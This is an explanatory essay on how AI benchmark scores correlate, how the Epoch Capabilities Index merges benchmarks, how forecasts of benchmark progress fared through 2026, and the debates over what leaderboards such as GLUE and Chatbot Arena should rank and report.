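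The experiments of 2018 and 2019 support the view that benchmark scores rose together because of a common cause, at least for the English reading tasks of the time. Adding layers to BERT, or compute to T5, raised scores on several tasks at once without work aimed at any one of them. Because researchers deliberately changed one factor, these results are stronger evidence of a common cause than any leaderboard correlation.

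In other experiments from those years, additional web and news text helped ALBERT on some tasks and hurt it on others, which suggests that the tasks draw on separate abilities. More training generally raised scores, but some gains depended on how closely the training text resembled the benchmark.

For recent models, the evidence is more mixed. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI calls this pattern "Claudiness" and takes it as a small sign that scores move together partly because of what developers choose to work on. Developers also invest heavily in specialised training data for particular industries, but they might do so even if training on one task improved others, so this is only weak evidence.

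Correlations alone can't show whether benchmark scores reflect a general dimension, because if developers improve two unrelated skills every year, scores on the two will correlate strongly across any table that spans several years. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they did not train on, and checking whether the results still follow the general dimension. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, though, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The sample of available tests is also skewed, because benchmarks on which the best models score badly attract more attention.

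### Models that make the same mistakes

If similar training partly explains why models get similar scores, the models should also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Counting only joint errors keeps two accurate models from looking similar because both are often right. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

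The models' errors were correlated, and substantially more so when the models shared a developer or base architecture. That fits the history of the GLUE leaderboard, where many entries were built on BERT. Correlated errors limit what teams can gain from ensembles, and they make the common practice of using one language model to grade another less reliable.

More accurate models also had more highly correlated errors, so models seem to make more of the same mistakes as they improve. Shared training data would explain this, but so would flaws in the questions. If a benchmark marks the wrong option as correct, good models will agree on the right one and be counted as mistaken, and such items make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Some wrong options are also closer to the truth than others, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that better models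 may prefer those. Flawed questions are a weaker explanation for the higher correlation between models that share a developer or architecture, since every model faces the same questions. That correlation is therefore better evidence that shared methods produce shared errors.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

GLUE averages nine tasks that every entrant attempts. An average of this kind fails over longer periods, because old benchmarks saturate and new models often have no scores on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It covers 41 benchmarks and assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

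score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models with scores on two benchmarks connect the difficulties of those benchmarks, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be on one scale even if they have no tests in common. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, compute or the identity of the developer. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, where they are most informative.

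The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale with two reference models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 was above the trend that Epoch AI had fitted to reasoning models released before Astra, though this is a single data point.

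The effect of a five-point rise on a benchmark's expected score depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 to both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. By the formula, moving from 169 to 174 raises the expected score from 87 to 91 percent on WeirdML and from 99.3 to 99.8 percent on ARC-AGI. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and a difficulty of 174, the expected score would rise from 40 to 50 percent. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well only for a short time. With ARC-AGI's slope, the expected score goes from 20 to 80 percent in about 13 points, while with WeirdML's it takes about 35.

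In November 2026, Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian calculation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable is 72 percent against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 percent against Claude Fable 5.1. Frontier models' scores hardly changed, with an average shift of about one point for models stronger than GPT-4.

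The index has the weaknesses of any one-dimensional summary. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) objects that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. On Epoch AI's scale, equal steps multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by equal factors. Replacing the logistic curve with another would keep much the same ranking of models but stretch some intervals and shrink others. The index therefore supports claims about how models rank better than claims about speed, such as that the pace of progress doubled.

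A high index value also doesn't guarantee good performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, but none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Growth, plateaus and bursts

A benchmark is saturated when its top scores are so high that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. This happens partly because, on a logistic curve, equal gains in capability bring smaller and smaller gains in score as a model moves past the benchmark's difficulty. Wrong labels can also keep the highest achievable score below 100 percent.

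In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues looked for this pattern across 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using results from Papers With Code, a public collection of benchmark scores. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more different dates. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort the record curves by shape, including only the 1,079 curves with at least five entries over at least a year.

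| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A benchmark's scores may level off because they have reached their ceiling, because the technology has stalled, or because researchers have lost interest and stopped submitting results. The last cause is common because benchmark use is very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, papers used the most popular 22 percent as often as all the others combined.

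To compare benchmarks, Ott and colleagues divided each new record's gain by the total rise from the first result to the last. By this measure, BERT-large's improvement on GLUE, from GPT's 72.8 to 80.5, was 40 percent of the total gain between the benchmark's launch and ALBERT's entry. The measure makes large jumps easy to spot, but it doesn't show how much room remains, so if researchers abandoned a benchmark when the best score was 60 percent, its progress would still count as complete.

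On the resulting map of language tasks, relative gains were modest until 2018, and large gains clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggested that language models improved sharply while benchmarks were not yet saturated. The cluster is what one would expect if a few pretrained models raised many scores at once. But it is slight, and the data are too uneven to date a breakthrough precisely, because they mix benchmarks that many teams worked on with others that received only a few submissions. From 2019, many benchmarks had no new records, and in 2020 researchers created fewer new benchmarks, most of them for inference and reasoning.

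When a benchmark's score curve has been flat for two years, forecasters cannot tell from its shape whether it has reached its ceiling or is about to jump. Of the curves Ott and colleagues studied, 22 percent did jump.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden made one of the more careful early forecasts in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI had published the scores of eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on eleven categories of task, such as translation and reading comprehension. The models had not been fine-tuned on these tasks. They got a handful of examples in the input. Finnveden proceeded in four steps:

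1. Rescale each category so that 0 is the score of random guessing and 1 is the best possible score.
2. Plot the rescaled scores against the models' loss on text.
3. Fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each category and extend them to lower losses.
4. Use the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how many parameters, how much text and how much compute a model would need to reach those losses.

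Most categories improved at similar rates and reached similar levels, which Finnveden found surprising for such different tasks. Part of the explanation is that people choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the models of the day. The outliers were arithmetic, unscrambling words and a set of entailment questions that people had written to fool language models. On arithmetic and unscrambling, small models made no progress and larger ones improved very fast. Finnveden thought this was because the tasks are narrow, so a model that has learned the trick can apply it every time.

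The choice of curve matters most near the maximum score. A straight line keeps rising at the same rate past 90 percent, so Finnveden expected it to be too optimistic there. The S-curve assumes that progress starts to slow at 50 percent, and he thought it more likely to be too pessimistic, since the data still looked straight. The data covered only the lower part of the curves, so it could not be used to determine where progress would slow.

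The extrapolation held up fairly well. Finnveden added results for Google's PaLM in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), and for PaLM-2 and GPT-4 the year after. GPT-4's average was right on the trend, with scores above it on school science questions and below it on pronoun puzzles and on reading with arithmetic. GPT-4 is a weak test, because OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks, and those four were nearly saturated. The relationship between loss and score held up better than the one between loss and compute. When the Chinchilla scaling rule replaced Kaplan's, the same graph implied faster progress, although no benchmark result had changed.

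### The contests on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. The questions covered four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The best score on MATH was then 6.9 percent, and the forecasters' median prediction for 2025 was 52 percent, which Steinhardt found startlingly high.

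A Google model scored 50.3 percent on MATH in mid-2022, about three years ahead of that forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first year's results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' predictions, and that the experts Steinhardt talked to had also expected less. The forecasts were too low partly because the platform limited how wide they could be. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result, but was 90 percent sure the MATH result would still have been above it.

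The forecasters seem to have missed the jump on MATH because the data available to them could not reveal it. The only published results at the time were for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and for GPT-3 answering directly. Researchers had not yet shown how much models gain from writing out intermediate steps and taking the most common of several answers. Those methods raised scores on mathematics far more than on tasks that don't require working through steps. The contest's forecasts tended to be too low, but progress on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images was slower than forecast.

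For the second round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had put 41 percent of his probability below it, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. Both are near the middle, as you would expect from a good forecast, but he had also learned from the first year how fast the scores could move.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

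Most of the later forecasts were also too low, though some were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey that asked respondents to predict end-of-2025 scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts over 18 months. Among the benchmarks, OSWorld tests simple computer use, Cybench tests hacking, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person.

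| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% at the end of 2025 (survey median) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% at the end of 2025 (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% at the end of 2025 (survey median) | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |

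Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a similar step to one from 10 to 20, and a much larger step than one from 10 to 12. In log-odds, the units of the logistic formula behind the Epoch index, those three steps are about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.

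Even on the right scale, a forecast can depend heavily on its starting point, as FrontierMath shows. The survey's baseline was 2 percent, or 24 percent once OpenAI's o3 model had appeared. A straight line in log-odds from 2 percent at the end of 2024 through 40.7 percent a year later reaches about 91 percent in September 2026, close to the actual 94. A line from 24 percent through the same point reaches only about 55. A forecaster who treated o3's jump as a one-off and measured the trend from there would have missed most of the later gain.

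Saturation did little to cause these errors. Nearly all the forecasts that missed were too low, whereas saturation makes forecasts too high, because a trend extended in a straight line overshoots as scores near the ceiling. But saturation does make forecasts less useful. Once FrontierMath is at 94 percent, we learn little about capability from its exact score in 2027, and a forecast like Todd's, of 97 percent for 2030, is no longer worth making.

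Forecasts of events, rather than scores, did worst. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and new mathematics. A benchmark trend doesn't show how wide that gap is, so extending the FrontierMath curve correctly would not have fixed this error. Even short-range forecasts became outdated. A forecaster reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that her mid-January forecast for METR's time horizon on software tasks was clearly too conservative by early March.

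Like the benchmark scores, these misses are not independent. The 2026 results on mathematics, programming and software tasks came from much the same models, so several forecasts failed together when a shared trend rose faster than expected. The misses are strong evidence that forecasters underrated progress in this period, but as evidence that forecasters always do so, they are closer to one observation than six. Other forecasts were about right or too high. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

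Forecasters can account for this dependence by forecasting a common index first, then the individual benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, uses the index for simple forecasts and for detecting sudden accelerations. If capability turns out five points higher than expected, a forecaster can calculate the effect on each benchmark from its difficulty and slope, and will expect the errors to be in the same direction. These forecasts still assume a trend in the index. Part of the gain in training efficiency grows with compute, so a slowdown in compute would lower the forecasts for all the benchmarks.

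## Arguments over what a leaderboard should rank

A forecaster who wants to account for a slowdown in compute needs to know how much compute went into each score, but GLUE and SuperGLUE did not factor it into their rankings. In the summer of 2019, between the releases of XLNet and RoBERTa, the NLP researcher Anna Rogers objected to this in a blog post called "How the Transformers broke NLP leaderboards".

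### Rank as evidence for a method

*Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* (2019) summarises her objection. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A model's place on a leaderboard depends only on its task score.
2. The score depends on the model's pretraining text, compute and training time as well as on its design.
3. Entries differ widely in all of these, and the ranking ignores the differences.
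4. A higher place therefore does not show that a design is better, and a record that comes from more data and compute is not research news.

The matched experiments of the following months supported the second and third steps, since RoBERTa got most of its gain over BERT without a new objective or architecture. The end of the fourth step is more doubtful. Liu and colleagues' new finding, that BERT had stopped training far too early, changed how people judged XLNet. But it came from their step-by-step runs, and RoBERTa's place on GLUE, 0.1 points above XLNet, could not have shown it.

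In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) estimated that BERT trained on 3.3 billion words, RoBERTa on about 28 billion and T5 on about 130 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. He attributed T5's lead over BERT on SuperGLUE mainly to scale, because both are transformers with similar objectives. He argued that ranking such systems compares combinations of design, text and compute, and that a design that learns well from a few dozen million words cannot rank high.

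Linzen wanted to keep the existing leaderboards and add others on which every entrant pretrains on the same text, including some where that text is under 100 million words. He wrote that an engineer who needs a finished model for a larger system can use the existing rankings, and that competition on a shared score lets some groups build tests while others build models.

### Stating what a score cost

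Aßenmacher and Heumann make the more modest proposal that anyone who claims one model is better than another should also state the amount of pretraining text and the training time. "XLNet beats BERT" would become "XLNet, with about eight and a half times the text and twenty times the compute, beats BERT". This requires no new experiments, and it lets readers see that the models differ in resources as well as ideas.

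Such a sentence still doesn't show how much of XLNet's lead would remain on equal terms. Only a matched run can show that, and in one at base size the lead shrank to a point or two. The figures can also be uncertain. Aßenmacher and Heumann put XLNet's training text at 126GB, and Linzen put it at 78GB. Estimates of its training cost varied even more, by a factor of eight. *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* estimates $250,000, while Synced reported $61,000, or possibly $30,720, because it was unclear whether the "512" in the XLNet paper referred to processors or to the cores inside them. A disclosure rule would need to specify the units, for instance words of text and floating-point operations.

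Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, think the chase for record scores is rooted in how conferences assign papers to reviewers. They discuss a 2020 post by Rogers, which opens with a reviewer who faulted a paper because its results "do not beat the state of the art models". They argue that when software sends a paper to reviewers who don't know its field, the writers need an argument that any reviewer can follow, and a record score is one. They propose better matching of papers to reviewers and stronger leadership in the field, but neither would change what a leaderboard records.

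Church and Kordoni prefer the example of TREC, a series of text-search evaluations run by the US government. Participants sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results, and the organisers compare kinds of system instead of naming a winner. In one track, neural language models such as BERT did best, other neural networks came next and traditional methods came last. Researchers learn more from this comparison than from a list of team names. But it doesn't answer Rogers's objection, because the BERT-like systems were also pretrained on a great deal of text.

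### What a ranking is worth to users

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, ask whether a leaderboard's ranking serves the people who use the models. They borrow the term utility from economics, where it means the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and treat both the leaderboard and the user as consumers of models. They admit this is an odd way to describe a leaderboard, but it lets them compare the two on the same terms.

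The leaderboard's utility depends only on rank, so making a model more accurate adds nothing until it overtakes the one above it, when the utility jumps. A user's utility rises with every improvement in accuracy and falls with size, delay and energy use, which don't affect the leaderboard's ranking. The exact utility function varies between users, but the argument holds as long as more accuracy never hurts and more delay never helps.

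Suppose an app developer values a model at

accuracy − 0.1 × delay in milliseconds − 0.01 × parameters in millions

The accuracies of 78, 81 and 92 in the table and the missing model's accuracy of about 85 percent come from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example. The other numbers and the formula are invented for illustration.

| System | Accuracy | Delay | Parameters | Rank by accuracy | Value to the developer |
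|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-based model | 92 | 100 ms | 340 million | 1 | 78.6 |
| New light model | 85 | 15 ms | 20 million | 2 | 83.3 |
| LSTM | 81 | 10 ms | 10 million | 3 | 79.9 |
| Word-sequence counts | 78 | 1 ms | 1 million | 4 | 77.9 |

The light model gives the developer 3.4 points more accuracy than the LSTM, which was the best choice until then. If its makers then raise its accuracy from 85 to 88, the developer gains another 3 points, but the ranking does not change. A model that scored 92.1 would rank first, but if it were ten times as large and as slow as the BERT-based one, the developer could not use it.

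A user who minds delay less than half as much, deducting 0.04 points per millisecond, would order the same four models differently, valuing the BERT-based model at 84.6 and the light one at 84.2. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can suit everyone. They want leaderboards to require entrants to report training time, model size, delay and energy use, so that each user can set weights and re-rank the models. They argue that voluntary reporting would not be enough because entrants have no reason to publish unflattering figures.

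Teams built small models such as ELECTRA and DistilBERT even though no leaderboard rewarded efficiency, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. Demand for models therefore partly makes up for what the ranking leaves out. Their example is also somewhat oversimplified, since a model with 85 percent would take second place, which goes unrewarded only if the winner gets nearly all the credit. Their point about reporting still holds despite both objections. But reporting size alone would not be enough, because a model like ALBERT can have few parameters and still need a lot of computation.

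Reporting these costs would not answer Rogers's question either. A user pays to run a model but may not care what somebody else spent on pretraining it, while a researcher choosing between two objectives cares about that spending and hardly at all about latency. The two complaints are easy to confuse because addressing either would add columns to the leaderboard, but the columns would be different.

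### Curves in place of single scores

A score marks one point on a curve that shows how a method improves with data or compute. Two methods can have curves that cross, and then neither is simply better. Take two invented methods whose error rates fall as power laws of compute C:

error of A = 20 × C^−0.1

error of B = 30 × C^−0.2

| Compute | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
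| 1 | 20.0% | 30.0% | A |
| 10 | 15.9% | 18.9% | A |
| 100 | 12.6% | 11.9% | B |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 7.5% | B |

The curves cross at about 58 units of compute, so A is better for a researcher with 10 units and B is better for a company with 1,000. If a rich team enters A with 1,000 units and a poorer one enters B with 100, A ranks first on the leaderboard, at 10.0 percent against 11.9, although B is better at both budgets.

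In machine translation, which system ranks higher has depended on the amount of training data. Older systems that translate phrase by phrase beat neural ones when there is little training text but lose to them when there is a lot. Experiments on small datasets alone would have misled the field about which approach to pursue. The transformer's lead over the LSTM and the value of sparse attention likewise depended on the compute available.

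The proposal that follows is to judge a new method by its curve of results across different amounts of data and compute, instead of by a single score. Researchers would report those results, benchmark makers would publish fixed subsets of their training data in several sizes, and everyone would measure compute on a standard platform. Supporters sometimes add that any architecture can top a leaderboard with enough resources. This is true in principle, but the amount needed may be absurd. In the example above, A would need about 17,000 units to match what B does with 1,000, and a gap that large makes B the better idea.

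Curves take less extra compute than they might seem to, since three more runs at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the full budget add 88 percent to the compute of the main run. They don't cover budgets above the largest run, where the next leaderboard entries will be, so someone still has to extrapolate, with the same kind of uncertainty as in Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM estimates.

Equal budgets would not make a ranking neutral either, because someone has to choose the tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reports that this choice greatly influences which method looks best. GLUE consisted mostly of classification tasks, which favoured BERT's training objective over next-word prediction. To do well, a method also has to appear at the right time and fit the techniques already in use.

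### The case for ranking by score alone

Despite these complaints, leaderboards have a good record. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes their basic rule as a single simple trick: entrants may do anything with the training data, and only the test score counts. Entrants have this freedom because nobody knows in advance which technique will matter. In 2018 and 2019 it was large-scale pretraining, which entrants found quickly through open competition.

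Some stricter rules might have slowed that discovery. If GLUE had followed Linzen's suggestion and required everyone to use the same pretraining text, the rule would have hidden fairly little, because RoBERTa got most of its gain on SQuAD 2.0 before its makers added any text. A cap on compute at BERT's level would have hidden much more, because all three teams that retrained BERT did well by training it longer. The defence is therefore a good argument against compute caps, a weak one against standard text, and no argument against disclosure, since disclosure rules don't forbid anything.

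Even critics acknowledge that shared scores have done good. Church and Kordoni recount that American research agencies largely stopped funding speech recognition and machine translation after scathing reports in the 1960s. Charles Wayne, an official at those agencies, revived the funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation, and it continued for about three decades because funders could measure progress. Such funders want to know whether the systems are improving and don't need to know why.

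Forecasters can make a similar claim. Someone who wants to know what AI systems can do this year needs the top score, even if half of it came from an ensemble or a larger budget, because the capability still exists. This is one reason the Epoch Capabilities Index leaves out compute and release dates. The argument is strong when the question is about present capabilities.

Forecasting next year's scores requires knowing what caused past gains, because some causes can't be repeated. A team can fix an undertrained recipe only once, but more compute can keep raising scores for as long as somebody pays for it. RoBERTa and ALBERT provide a rough check. On the SQuAD 2.0 test set, RoBERTa beat BERT by 6.7 points with about 17 times the compute. A forecaster who credited compute with the whole rise would have expected about 5.4 points from each further tenfold increase. But Liu and colleagues' step-by-step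 runs show that training RoBERTa for five times as long added only 1.7 points, or 2.4 per tenfold increase. With nearly ten times RoBERTa's compute, a single ALBERT model then scored 1.1 points higher than RoBERTa.

Even the better estimate was too high, partly because scores were approaching the ceiling and partly because ALBERT had a different design and used its compute differently. It was still much closer than the first estimate of 5.4, which the recipe fix had inflated. A leaderboard would not have shown that inflation.

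Mistaking a lasting cause of progress for a one-time one harms a forecast just as much. Anyone who treated o3's jump on FrontierMath as a single leap would have made this mistake. Knowing the cause therefore doesn't always make a forecast more cautious, but it helps forecasters choose which trend to extend. To make that choice, they need the data and compute figures that the ranking leaves out.

### Chatbot Arena and best-of-N entries

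Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, has taken over much of GLUE's former role. Users type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, a company that enters its own models in the Arena.

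Their main charge is that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. If every measured rating contains some luck, the highest of N ratings will on average be above the true one:

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r]

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

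Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much testing private versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a gain of about 100 points from 10 private versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, and Arena objects that they chose the spread of ratings arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It adds that the scores of the two identical copies lie within each other's margins of error.

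The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are 95 percent intervals. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 21 points too high on average through luck alone. This is well above Arena's estimate, mainly because these copies had fewer votes, but well below 100. Any larger gain has to come from real differences between the versions. Arena regards such gains as a good thing, since the leaderboard helps companies find their best model. The score then fairly measures the published model if the company publishes the version it tested, which Singh and colleagues say Arena does not guarantee. It is a poor basis for comparing companies' methods, because a company with weaker models and 27 attempts can outrank a stronger rival with one.

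The other charge is about unequal access to data, since companies whose models answer more requests collect more examples of what Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 30 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test set, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. That is a fair caution, but the experiment illustrates Rogers's argument in a new setting, with undisclosed training data moving a model up the ranking while hardly changing its ability elsewhere.

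Singh and colleagues proposed five rules:

- no withdrawing of scores after submission
- a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time
- equal treatment of proprietary and open models when the organisers retire them
- a sampling method that favours models whose ratings are still uncertain
- a full list of retired models

Arena said it would state openly that every company may test several versions, and that it would mark the models it retires. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived. It did not accept a ban on withdrawing scores. None of the five rules requires entrants to report how much data or compute they used.

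### What leaderboards ask for now

Few leaderboards took up the proposals of 2019 and 2020. The SNLI leaderboard, for an entailment dataset, listed each model's size but didn't use it in the ranking, and a 2020 question-answering contest called EfficientQA limited the size of entries. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky already described such practices as exceptions. The Chatbot Arena records that Singh and colleagues collected include each model's rating, date, number of contests, licence and developer, but not its data or compute.

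A strict rule requiring entrants to disclose training details would now be difficult to impose. Proprietary models took part in 54 to 70 percent of Arena contests from January 2024 to March 2025, and their makers often keep those details secret. A leaderboard that rejected every entry without them would lose many of the strongest systems and, as a result, its value as a record of what AI can do. The loss would have been much smaller in 2019, because Google and Facebook published their text sizes, batch sizes and step counts anyway.

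Papers with Code, the collection of scores that Ott and colleagues had studied, sorted its results by task, dataset and metric. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reports that Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. The address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the leaderboards are gone. Codesota has an interest in this account because it hopes to succeed the site. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, May 2026) announced a revival built by a Hugging Face engineer, who uses AI agents to extract scores from papers and checks the results himself. Its leaderboards can show several metrics for one benchmark, so they could include a column on cost.

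Developers increasingly choose their own tests. In 2025, eleven large AI companies highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases, and 63 percent of those benchmarks were used by only one company. By contrast, the BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT papers all reported results on GLUE and SQuAD, so anyone who retrained one of those models had scores to compare with.
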